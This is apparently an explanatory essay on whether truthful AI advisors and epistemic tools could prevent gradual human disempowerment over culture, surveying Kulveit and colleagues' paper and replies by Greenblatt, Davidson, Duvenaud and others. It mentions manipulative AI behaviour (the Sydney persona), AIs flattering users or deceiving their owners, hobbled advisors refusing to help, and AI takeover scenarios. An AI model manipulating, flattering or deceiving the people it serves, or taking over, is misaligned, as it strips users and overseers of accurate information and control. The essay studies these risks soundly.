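# Can AI advisors and epistemic tools counter cultural disempowerment?

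## How could AI weaken human influence over culture?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without a sudden takeover. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerned an abrupt event, in which a powerful system deceives its makers and seizes control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud described the slower route in "Gradual Disempowerment", which they posted on arXiv, a server for research papers, in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the version in the proceedings of that July's International Conference on Machine Learning, warn of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". As a position paper it contains an argument and no experiment. The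 argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people, broadly, what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both holds weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
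4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. If they drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

In AI safety, an "aligned" AI is one that does what its users or makers want. The word can also be applied to whole societies. An economy is aligned with its citizens to the extent that it gives them what they want.

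The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Dependence is harder to see than deliberate control, because no society has ever been without it. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them alive, fairly healthy and willing to turn up, whatever its rulers think of them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire. If the government no longer needs these people, only goodwill and formal rights protect them. But dependence only ensures that enough people survive and stay useful to keep a system running, which falls well short of ensuring their welfare. Plantation slavery, for example, depended entirely on human labour.

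### Ideas and their hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and they treat it as something that evolves. A cultural variant is an idea, practice, belief or value that competes with others to spread and persist. Evolution requires only that variants differ, that some spread better than others, and that copies resemble their originals. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a later essay by Kulveit, illustrates this with recipes for Black Forest cake. Some versions taste better, use local ingredients or photograph well, and those spread. Human memory, attention and survival ruled out recipes that are millions of words long or kill the cook, so nobody had to forbid them.

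The essay's title refers to a grimmer case. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonizers. An epidemic among the herds made this easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The belief died out with the community that had acted on it. Kulveit compares it to a disease so deadly that its carriers die before they can infect many others. This kind of selection is a weak safeguard, because ideologies that direct violence at outsiders leave their own carriers alive and have spread very well.

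Kulveit argues that if ideas come to spread mainly from one AI to another, there will no longer be a limit on how much they harm people, much as a virus that lives mostly in one species is under no evolutionary pressure to spare a second. Kulveit finds it more plausible that ideas will persuade people to pour resources into the AI systems that spread them, and does not expect a repeat of the cattle-killing.

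One reader objected that this argument proves too much. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds, yet they have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. A second reader asked why ideas that do not need a group should be hostile to it rather than indifferent. That question narrows the claim. If culture no longer needs human minds, harmful culture can survive, but something else has to produce it, such as competition for money, attention or computing power.

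Tom Davidson doubts much of Kulveit's paper, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls it "a great point" that cultural evolution has so far stayed within bounds that keep people economically productive, and that those bounds will disappear once AI makes human labour obsolete. Davidson is considering people as workers, while Kulveit considers them as carriers of ideas. People might do no paid work and still be the main audience for songs and doctrines. A doctrine would then still have to appeal to them, but it would no longer have to leave them able to earn a living.

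### What changes when AI does the work of culture

The printing press and broadcasting changed how ideas travelled, but people still wrote, chose and read them. Recommendation algorithms took over part of the choosing, and generative AI can now do some of the writing. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI may increasingly mediate the creation, transmission and selection of culture. Some of this has begun. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) points to text from large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) in parliamentary speeches, song lyrics, film scripts and messages to colleagues and loved ones. It also presents evidence that such text is already affecting the criteria by which AI researchers judge scientific papers, which is an effect on selection as well as creation.

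People also take part in culture by talking to one another, and Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers losing these conversations the deepest change. People work out what they value by arguing with friends, teachers and rivals who live under roughly the same conditions. When the companion, tutor or debating partner is an AI, that check against shared human experience weakens.

AI systems may favour different cultural variants from the ones people favour. In an experiment published in 2025 by Laurito and colleagues, including Kulveit, five language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film plots. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reconstructed the results from 21,828 valid choices. The models picked product descriptions by GPT-4, an OpenAI model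 from 2023, between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favours its own prose. Across the three sets of items, the estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 4.6, so the data show no clear favouritism. The models share the preference. This is more troubling for the cultural argument than self-preference would be, because rival models' preferences for their own styles would partly cancel out, while a shared preference pushes in one direction. It also lets anyone who wants to get past AI selectors write for all of them at once. However, in the runs that recorded the order of the two texts, that order typically decided about 40% of the items. The models are also old, and a preference among product blurbs is quite different from a preference among moral or political ideas.

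*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which large groups of people invented shared categories for unfamiliar things. Weak biases in individual judgement were enough to predict which categories a whole group would settle on, even though its members thought quite differently from one another. Groups that mix people and AIs may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to dismiss a bias because it looks small in a single choice.

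AI could also speed up cultural change, because AI systems can produce and test variants far faster than people can. People learned to discount advertising, chain letters and demagogues through long experience of the harm they caused. Kulveit and colleagues expect that faster cultural change would leave people less time to learn this kind of resistance, though nobody knows how much time they need. AI might also help people learn faster, and critics who think honest AI advice would prevent the loss of human influence over culture base their argument on this possibility.

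### The Sydney persona

The paper's example of AI culture shaping later AI is Sydney, a persona that emerged more or less by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was volatile and manipulative, and some users sought more of it. Microsoft changed the product within weeks, but by then transcripts had reached newspapers, blogs and social networks, and from there the training data for later models.

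The Sydney persona reappeared in later models. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen reported striking samples of it from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, before any tuning for good behaviour. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models from five companies write 4,536 children's fables, a third of them after the bare instruction "You are Sydney". Newer models could play the part, and one of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even reproduced Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases, which probably came from a faulty setting in the original chatbot.

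This is thin evidence for a large claim. The models in the fable study played Sydney because someone asked them to, as they would play Sherlock Holmes, and Branwen anticipates the response that a model trained on the web will of course know who Sydney is. Sydney's words also reached later models through many people. Users coaxed the persona out, and journalists and bloggers passed it on because it was alarming and funny. Sahoo therefore overstates the case by describing Sydney as a strain that the training loop propagated and humans did not.

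A controlled experiment gives more evidence about the strength of the loop. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about how AIs behave. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave notably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misbehaviour score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. What people and machines write about AI can therefore make AI behave better or worse, and whoever selects the training text has some control over which.

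### Degrees of loss, and who could correct them

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks even as they gain materially. They would still write, sing and worship, perhaps with more leisure and better tools, but AI systems would make most of the culture that circulated. In absolute disempowerment, people lose any real influence, and possibly the means to meet basic needs. They would no longer be able to understand or affect their own culture.

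The paper compares this situation to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which survive inside a larger society whose direction they do not set. The comparison is uncomfortable and in one respect misleading, because conquest and forced assimilation put those cultures in that position, and the paper's scenario has no conqueror. But it shows that a culture can carry on, and even recover, while the decisions that matter to it are made elsewhere. Living standards may also rise during relative disempowerment, so comfort would be a poor sign that people still have influence. Both degrees of disempowerment differ from power concentration, in which a few people gain control while most lose it, because here the rich and powerful eventually lose control too.

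As AI replaces people, the economy, the state and culture all come to need them less at about the same time. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can redistribute the gains. If the state stops responding to the public, public anger can push it to change. If culture changes for the worse, people with money and votes can fund something better or legislate for it. Each remedy is reasonable on its own, but each relies on a system that is itself becoming less dependent on people.

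Suppose a government taxes AI companies to support workers who have lost their jobs. The workers' basic needs are met, but the government now relies on the companies for revenue instead of the workers, and the companies can spend their remaining money on lobbying and media. The state has taken on the job of protecting people it depends on less. This doesn't prove that every safeguard would fail. A state with strong courts and contested elections might keep protecting people for a long time, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how fast the state's dependence on people would weaken compared with how fast people could restore it.

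### The paper's own remedies

The paper's remedies look much like the tools its critics propose, and some definitions help in comparing them. An AI advisor is an AI that a person consults about what is true or what to do, and the person may ignore its advice. An AI representative, which the paper calls a "delegate", acts for a person, for instance by negotiating or investing. An epistemic tool helps people find out what is true, for example by checking claims, tracing sources or forecasting.

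Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence through regulation and taxes, and strengthening human influence directly. To strengthen human influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that advocate for people faithfully and can keep pace with other AIs, better forecasting tools, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in fields such as law and science. They also call for research into how to align whole societies, since aligning each AI with its user may not be enough.

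Sahoo has responded to the call for measurement by proposing an index for culture. It is a weighted sum of four scores: the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, the amount of cultural contact between humans relative to contact with AI, and the diversity of AI output relative to that of human work from the same country. Recommendation algorithms already decide so much that the distribution score would probably be low today, so a low score does not by itself show that people have lost control.

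Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI gets better at describing the current state of a culture, it gets worse at predicting where the culture will go, because the AI now also acts within the culture and changes it. They model this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though it is more an analogy than a law. Still, forecasting is harder when many people read and act on the forecasts than when the forecaster only observes.

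A delegate can keep up with other AIs because the person it acts for does not have to think through each decision. That may protect the person's interests, but it also takes more human thought out of the system, and dependence on human thought was one of the two sources of human influence that the paper set out to preserve. With an advisor, the person still makes each decision, but only at human speed.

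Making it easier for people to exert influence would probably not be enough if the culture itself had drifted. Better tools help people act on their preferences, but people take many of those preferences from the culture around them, a point Kulveit has taken much further. If AI-made media shaped someone's loyalties, even a perfectly faithful AI delegate would bargain for those loyalties.

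## Would people with truthful AI advisors see the danger and stop it?

Soon after the paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in an online discussion with several of its authors. He argued that if engineers learn to build an AI that reliably does what one particular person wants, at little extra cost, people will ask such AIs where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead. If the AIs answer that humans would lose all control, people will choose something else. They need not be public-spirited to do this, because shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their own power. Greenblatt expects them to be too shrewd to put an AI in charge that answers to a mission statement instead of to them. If a few organisations escaped human control anyway, he argued, other people's AI advisors would notice, and the courts could deal with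 those organisations.

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but relies more on cooperation. Davidson expects the people who control the leading states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen, to want truthful AI, which will show them what they are heading for and help them agree to stop. Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other once but does better by cooperating if they expect to keep playing. Davidson also thinks that by the time a coup or an AI takeover is visible it may be too late to respond, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it unfolds, with powerful AI to help them. Davidson therefore suggests leaving much of the work on it until then.

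The advisors in both arguments have to be truthful, in the sense that they report what the evidence supports even when the user or the seller would prefer something else. The objection then needs four things to hold:

1. A capable and truthful advisor is available.
2. People with power consult it.
3. It warns them.
4. They can act on the warning in time.

All four conditions must hold for the same people, because a warning is of little use if it reaches only those who have already lost their influence.

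### Who would get a truthful advisor?

Kulveit responded to Greenblatt by questioning who the "we" asking the AI would be. He imagined someone putting the question to a polite, well-behaved AI. The AI confirms that people are losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then declines to advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned systems are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. The advisor is truthful about the problem but doesn't help the person fix it, so Greenblatt's objection holds only if advisors are free to help as well as honest.

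In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, Duvenaud called aligned AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but also explained why it might fail. He said nearly everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, but a government would also have reasons to stop AI from helping anyone organise a really effective protest. It might keep the fully obedient version for itself while the public got "hobbled" ones. If everybody received a much better AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity, Duvenaud would expect things to go well. He thinks it more likely that better AIs will spread gradually, roughly from the most powerful people to the least, and that people will use them mostly to compete.

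These replies are strong for ordinary citizens but weak for presidents and chief executives, who would be the first to get the unhobbled version. Kulveit answers that a government's AIs will serve the institution, not the person who nominally heads it. If the US government's AIs serve the state in general, he argues, officials end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they serve the president personally, the country has turned from a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked in return why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goal of protecting its people. A simpler objection is that a president whose government ran on institutional AI could still privately ask a different AI where this was leading.

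Davidson, trying to argue against himself, describes the more serious threat to the supply of truthful AI. In this scenario, sellers compete by offering AIs that subtly flatter their users, and users come to prefer them. Developers stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad. States want AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. A company that does not want to admit any of this may deceive its own owners and staff, who then lack truthful AI too. A minority would still want the truth, but others would take the minority's warnings as attacks on their status. They would ignore rigorous studies showing that their AIs reasoned badly, and those AIs would be reliable wherever anyone could check them.

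Davidson found this objection more convincing than expected, but still doubts that it is a large risk. Davidson replies that customers will demand truthfulness on questions they can check, and that the habit may carry over to other questions. Davidson adds that companies could run truthful models internally even if they did not sell them. The first reply is weakest on questions customers can't check, which are the ones the objection is about. A coding assistant that gives false reports about whether a program runs will quickly lose customers, but an assistant that gives overly optimistic answers about how much influence people will have in fifty years may never lose any, because nobody can check those answers until much later.

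One proposed remedy is to let companies other than a model's developer decide how it behaves. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes requiring AI developers to give third parties deep access for fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour. The "intelligence curse" is another name for the worry that institutions will neglect people they no longer need. Competing firms could then adapt the best models to the interests of different users, without the security risks of publishing the models. Duvenaud has said that users may get AI that is fully on their side only when they physically own it, but he also fears that open models would help people make biological weapons. Greenblatt's proposal would meet much of that worry. It would help most against sellers who had lost interest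 in truthful AI, but a government set on controlling what AIs may say could regulate the third parties as well.

### Would leaders ask, and would the answer be right?

Leaders often take worse advice than they could have had. In reply to Davidson, Duvenaud granted that truthful advisors might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisors.

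Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, calls the underlying problem the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If people lack wisdom, an AI built to satisfy their preferences will not supply it. Greenblatt treats a bad outcome as a sign that the AI was not really serving its user, since nobody wants to end up powerless. Byrnes points out that people also want to avoid upsetting the status quo, to keep their cherished beliefs and to not think too hard about certain subjects. These wants conflict with their long-term interests, and an AI cannot satisfy both. When a choice has one good consequence and one bad one, the AI can change what the user prefers by making one of them more vivid. An AI could therefore follow its user's preferences faithfully and still produce a result that the user hates.

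Developers could instead build an AI that favours the preferences people would endorse after reflection. Byrnes thinks this might work but sees several problems. The wisdom would come from the developers, who would decide which of a user's wishes count. People who are not yet wise would still choose which AI to buy and whether to listen to it. And an AI designed to make its users wiser is in some sense manipulating them, so its makers would have to get it right the first time. Byrnes presents this as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, and does not side with either.

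Greenblatt's claim survives some of this because it assumes so little. He accepts that powerful people may delude others, or block or corrupt their access to advisors. But he does not believe that very powerful people would be deluded by the organisations they run before they had asked for any advice at all. Ministers do ask whether a reform will lose them their jobs. Byrnes's law applies more strongly when the honest answer would also require the leader to give up something else, such as a profitable product or a military lead.

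A truthful advisor must also be able to recognize the danger. Duvenaud compares disempowered people to a turkey whose daily meals are equally consistent with the farmer meaning well and with the farmer fattening it. One participant in the discussion with Greenblatt suggested that companies may build AIs that are superhuman at profitable work but still poor at foreseeing slow social change, which offers little training data and no quick feedback. Another reader said that advisors might give enough warning of extinction but not of relative disempowerment. Cultural disempowerment is likely to be hard to recognize because people would go on enjoying the culture.

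Duvenaud and a few colleagues, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, are working on a way to test such forecasts. They are training language models only on text written before a cutoff, such as 1930, and asking them how likely various headlines from 1940 would have been. If a forecasting method does well on the past, there is more reason to trust it when it is applied to a current model to forecast the 2030s. One difficulty is that mislabelled documents keep leaking later knowledge into the old text. Even the questions can reveal information about the future, since anyone asked by a visitor from the future whether Lithuania was about to invade Canada would start to worry about it. Duvenaud hopes eventually for forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, which markets have little incentive to supply. These could make it easier for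 a politician to justify a difficult step, though everyone expects the future to be harder to predict than the past was.

### Acting on the warning

Krueger told Greenblatt that asking AI for advice, instead of letting it decide, was too uncompetitive to be realistic. He argued that if an AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people make an informed decision will not survive. He imagined two teams of humans and AIs, of which only the more powerful would survive the week. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in team B give the same instruction, but add that they must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

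Greenblatt replied that people can let an AI make all their decisions and still ask it, or another one, how to hold on to their power. Who makes the decisions matters little, Greenblatt argued, as long as people ultimately get to spend the profits. Greenblatt also questioned the rule that only one team survives, and asked whether team B's disadvantage would be a one-time loss or a continuing one.

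Greenblatt and Krueger disagree mainly about that last question. Suppose, for illustration, that team B gives up a tenth of its resources once to stay in charge. It then stays 90% as large as team A. If instead team A doubles in size every year while team B, because of its extra checks, grows by only 90% a year, then after fifty years team B is about 8% as large as team A. Greenblatt expects something close to the one-time loss, because a well-aligned AI can help keep its successors aligned. Krueger expects the losses to continue, because verifying that an AI is trustworthy takes time and money even when it is. He also thinks many people would accept if an AI truthfully offered to build a successor that would win the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned.

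In that case the advisor works perfectly and the warning still fails. One of the paper's authors described a similar bargain in reply to Davidson: a leader might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI takes over the leader's domain and does as it pleases. Everyone who takes such a deal becomes a more dangerous competitor in the meantime, which puts pressure on those who would rather refuse. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if it is easy, but otherwise they may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open", as European governments did before the First World War, when many people could see the danger and their efforts to prevent it made things worse.

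AI might lower that cost. Duvenaud suggests that if rival leaders all trusted the same neutral model, they could more easily justify sacrifices it advised were necessary. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, raised the more ambitious idea of an AI that every party could inspect and that would then enforce their agreement. Davidson describes an obstacle to this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he argues against his own view. To check that another country's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would have to examine the other AI's code and training data. The other country won't allow that until it trusts the examining AI, which nobody has verified either. Duvenaud adds that AIs may find new coordination tools easier to use than people do, so better tools could favor the AIs.

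The timing also casts doubt on Davidson's advice to wait and respond later. Duvenaud expects people's ability to coordinate to grow while their influence shrinks, and does not know which will happen first. In the future he considers most likely, people slowly lose their connection to the state, perhaps until much of the military runs on AI, and then a coup or some other sudden takeover completes their disempowerment. Waiting for clear evidence would be reasonable if the loss stayed slow, but not if the slow stage removes the defences against a sudden takeover.

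### If only some people listen

A participant in the discussion with Greenblatt tried to show that the objection holds even though many people ignore advice. The participant drew on the "strategy-stealing assumption", which AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about in 2019. The assumption is that people with equally capable AIs could copy whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, so each group should roughly keep its initial share of influence.

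Christiano noted that people might lose influence over the future because they care about other things. If humans hold 99% of the world's resources but spend only a tenth of them on influencing the future, while an unaligned AI holds 1% and spends it all, the AI ends up with nearly 10% of the influence. But this loss happens only once. The same could be true if people ignore their advisors. If only one person in a hundred listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold. That would be a terrible loss but not a total one, and the listeners could use what they kept to help the others.

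Byrnes answered that some goods cannot be divided in this way. Suppose AI companies are racing to cut back human oversight, and half the people in charge let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end the race. If the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race goes on. Byrnes's second example is from the early COVID-19 pandemic, when US rules hindered testing. If half the officials had asked an AI how to permit testing and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment, the tests might well have stayed illegal. For coordination problems, it matters that nearly everyone with a say listens.

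Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reply about private wealth, which a careful minority can invest and keep, but a poor one about treaties and laws. Davidson concedes this when arguing against himself. He says that if people voted on how to use the resources of space, a truth-seeking minority would lose, because it cannot copy the majority's advantage in votes. Culture falls between these cases, since a community can preserve its own songs and beliefs, as the Amish do, but cannot by itself choose what the society around it will read and watch.

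### Can people oversee what they cannot check?

The paper raises the concern that politicians may still formally decide but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson quotes this passage and replies that it all seems good, provided the AI is well aligned. Davidson argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that once far better decision-makers exist, relying on human judgement may look like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, refusing to hand over control could itself be a grave mistake. Davidson also thinks that giving every citizen an AI that actively represents their political interests could fix many of the problems of oversight.

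The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided that people would, on reflection, say yes if the AIs ever asked whether they approved of how things were going. The two sides still dispute how anyone would know that this approval meant something. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what oversight is worth when the overseers do not understand what is happening, know that they would make worse decisions, and expect to lose their positions if they slow things down by arguing.

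People already oversee experts whose work they cannot check. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but can see whether the operation worked, ask another surgeon, and sue. Advice on how to run a society is harder to oversee because its results may take decades to appear. A second AI can offer another opinion, but Żatuchin studied models from rival companies and found that they shared a preference for machine-written text, and two advisors with the same bias will not catch each other's mistakes. The power to dismiss an AI matters only while people can replace it or manage without it. Oversight through AI can still be human oversight even if people follow none of the reasoning, but only if they keep that power and have some independent way to judge the results.

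### Who would keep power?

Kulveit doubts that formal power would protect even the people at the top. Britain's government, for example, acts in the King's name, but he has very little say in what it does. One reader replied that British kings did not lose their power smoothly or without anyone noticing. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Those kings could see what was happening to them, so better information would not have been enough to save them. But their power passed to other people, so the example gives no reason to think that people could lose power without other people gaining it.

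The objection is strongest on this narrower point. If owners, ministers and generals could each keep some power by acting alone, it is hard to see why all of them would fail to do so after a clear warning. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Power could become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it, if the few who own capital and control AI let markets, competition and cultural change erode everyone else's influence.

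The people who kept control could easily pay to keep everyone alive, since feeding the whole population now costs around 1% of the world's output, but Greenblatt said that the typical person should not find this reassuring. Another participant objected that one to three people might end up in charge, perhaps immortal and free to make their own values permanent. If truthful advisors help only a few people keep control, most people lose their influence over culture much as the paper describes, and whether they regain it depends on what those few choose to do.

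## Can advisors protect people whose wants are shaped by AI-made culture?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks ordinary people can keep culture under human control through what they choose to read, watch and pay for. Davidson accepts that AI will probably supply most of the culture people consume, but argues that as long as people have much more money than AIs do, they will determine demand and suppliers will have to please them. Davidson applies the same argument to culture that AIs make for one another, reasoning that if it makes those AIs worse to deal with, and people can tell, they will spend their money on other AIs.

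### Consumers as a check on culture

People also buy things that harm them, and Davidson says TikTok already exploits psychological weaknesses. Davidson expects imitation to limit the damage, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and money, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will gain both. Everyone else, including the next generation, will copy the people who are flourishing. This can work even if nobody understands why a habit is harmful, and an advisor could speed it up by pointing out the pattern early.

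Copying successful people protects best against habits that quickly harm the people who have them. Smoking stayed glamorous for decades because the harm came so late. Other ideas benefit the people who hold them at everyone else's expense, and imitation would spread those. Davidson describes such a case as an objection to his own argument. In his scenario, people who hand more control to AI get ahead of their neighbours while humanity loses ground. They then adopt beliefs that justify this, such as successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place. More cautious people start fewer AI companies and become a shrinking minority. Anyone who copied the most successful people would therefore copy successionists.

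Duvenaud described a similar pressure in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 podcast interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. He argued that incentives for growth shape culture and that aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular.

Davidson doubts that culture would change this much. Radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and Davidson expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch with the places where culture is made. The author added that mass immigration can change a culture, and that spending more and more time with many AIs would have a similar effect.

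In a discussion of the paper, Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, said he could imagine AI friends and entertainment tailored ever more closely to each person. But he doubted that the public could be so thoroughly fooled about the state of the world that shareholders, voters and politicians would all give up their power. He asked why, if people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods, no politician would win by promising to stop.

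The example is deliberately absurd, and it is persuasive because people know when they are hungry, whatever they have been watching. Davidson likewise relies on people's instinct to stay alive, though that instinct can fail for a time, as it did among the Xhosa. But Kulveit's argument is about what people want once they have enough to eat, which accurate news does not determine. He does not expect AI-made culture to starve its audience.

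### Where preferences come from

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* begins with the large crosses that Kulveit sees on mountain tops when he climbs in the Alps. Biology explains why people want good food and comfortable temperatures, but it is hard to see a biological need for crosses on mountain tops. Economists do not usually try to explain such wants either, and tend to take people's preferences as given and ask how people will act on them.

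Kulveit criticises economists more broadly in his February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. He argues that those who write about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, often assume that some quantities will change while the basic structure stays the same.

He made a narrower version of this criticism in his reply to Davidson. He wrote that culture largely sets preferences and that "to some extent culture is what the consumers are made of". Whoever makes nearly all the culture therefore also shapes the demand that Davidson expects to constrain the makers.

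Kulveit's example is Elon Musk. Kulveit says anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on US Twitter. Many of these people have almost no economic power and live mainly on what their posts earn. Kulveit says they influence what Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. Kulveit also says Musk often holds ideas that are bad for him, which would be surprising if wealth protected people from harmful culture.

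Davidson answered that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, as the imitation argument predicts. If an idea had left him addicted to his phone, it would not have spread. Davidson also thought the analogy failed because people will own the AIs that make culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences.

The Musk example suggests that money gives people little protection against ideas. It is weaker evidence that suppliers can create whatever demand they like, because people who earn a living from their posts have to write what an audience already enjoys. Suppliers and audiences influence each other, and neither Kulveit nor Davidson measures which influence is stronger.

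Arguing on Kulveit's behalf, Duvenaud asked why people already mass-produce clickbait if owning the means of making culture leads them to make good culture. He expects many owners to let their AIs pursue money and influence by any means that work. The owners will often be shareholders in companies that compete to make the most clickable posts, and the resulting culture may be one that none of them wants.

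He gave 80,000 Hours a present-day version. People who watch short videos may regret the time they spend, and the makers know what they are making. But a maker who switches to long educational videos loses viewers, and giving every maker an aligned AI would not change that incentive. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, compared this to addictive drugs, where there is money both in treating addiction and in inventing more addictive drugs, and markets have not solved the problem.

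Giving every viewer an aligned AI might do more. Someone who regrets an evening of short videos has conflicting wishes, and an advisor can help them act on the one they endorse the next morning, for example by blocking the app. Davidson's argument is strongest for such viewers, because they already want something better and only need help choosing it. An advisor can't help in this way if the viewer is content and regrets nothing.

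### Whose preference is it?

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could study whether harmful culture lowers people's status soon enough for others to notice, or whether a change in someone's feed alters what they later choose for themselves. They could also study how often owners give up profit to improve what they publish.

Suppose researchers found that AI-made films had led a million people to prefer AI companions to human friends, and that all of them were happy with the change. Davidson could correctly say that these people got what they wanted, and Kulveit could correctly reply that the films had led them to want it. Whether the viewers lost any influence depends on what makes a preference someone's own, which researchers could not settle by running a larger study.

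A preference can come from culture and still be a person's own, since otherwise hardly anyone would have preferences of their own. People who love the summit crosses probably learned to love them from parents, priests and neighbours. Kulveit therefore needs another difference between the old culture and the new. The one he gives is that ideas used to depend on people to carry them, which limited how harmful the ideas could become.

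Another test is whether people would keep a preference if they knew how they had acquired it. They might reject a taste that a company cultivated for profit but keep one they learned from a grandmother. An advisor could help by explaining where a taste came from. But people judge their preferences by other values, which they also learned somewhere. Someone who grew up on AI-made stories might learn exactly how the stories had shaped them and still approve of the result.

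In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agreed with Kulveit that culture will shift in favour of handing decisions to AI even if people keep their money, because ordinary economic competition will push it that way, but he considers this dangerous mainly if the AI is badly misaligned. One of the paper's authors had argued that the economy and culture could easily make each other worse. Davidson replied that the paper had not made clear why the economy, culture and the state, which start out fairly healthy, would not keep one another healthy instead. Neither side showed which outcome is more likely.

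### Would an AI representative for everyone even the contest?

An advisor leaves each person to act alone against organisations with far more resources, so the paper also recommends AI representatives. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that these would not be enough, because corporations and states also pursue goals and will have AIs of their own. He finds it strange to hope for an AI that serves you personally while expecting none to serve the US government or the AI companies. Every citizen might get a minimum amount of computing power, but anyone who paid for more would have a stronger representative.

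Kulveit considers whether the gap between cheap and powerful AI models would merely reproduce today's inequality. Someone who sues a large corporation already faces a better legal team, but those lawyers are human, so the person has some chance of outsmarting the best of them. With AI, Kulveit expects a cheap model to lose to the most powerful one running at full capacity. He also thinks corporations have more to gain from AI than individuals do. A human brain is already good at thinking for one person, while a corporation has to spread its thinking over many people, who lose information and get in one another's way.

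To make the contest concrete, Kulveit divides all the agency in the world, meaning roughly the power to pursue goals, into 60% for people, 20% for corporations and 20% for states. He says the figures are only illustrative, and he does not estimate how much AI would add to each. Suppose, then, that AI doubles people's power and multiplies that of corporations and states by five:

| | Before AI | Multiplier | After AI | Share after AI |
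|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 2 | 120 | 37.5% |
| Corporations | 20 | 5 | 100 | 31.25% |
| States | 20 | 5 | 100 | 31.25% |
| Total | 100 | | 320 | 100% |

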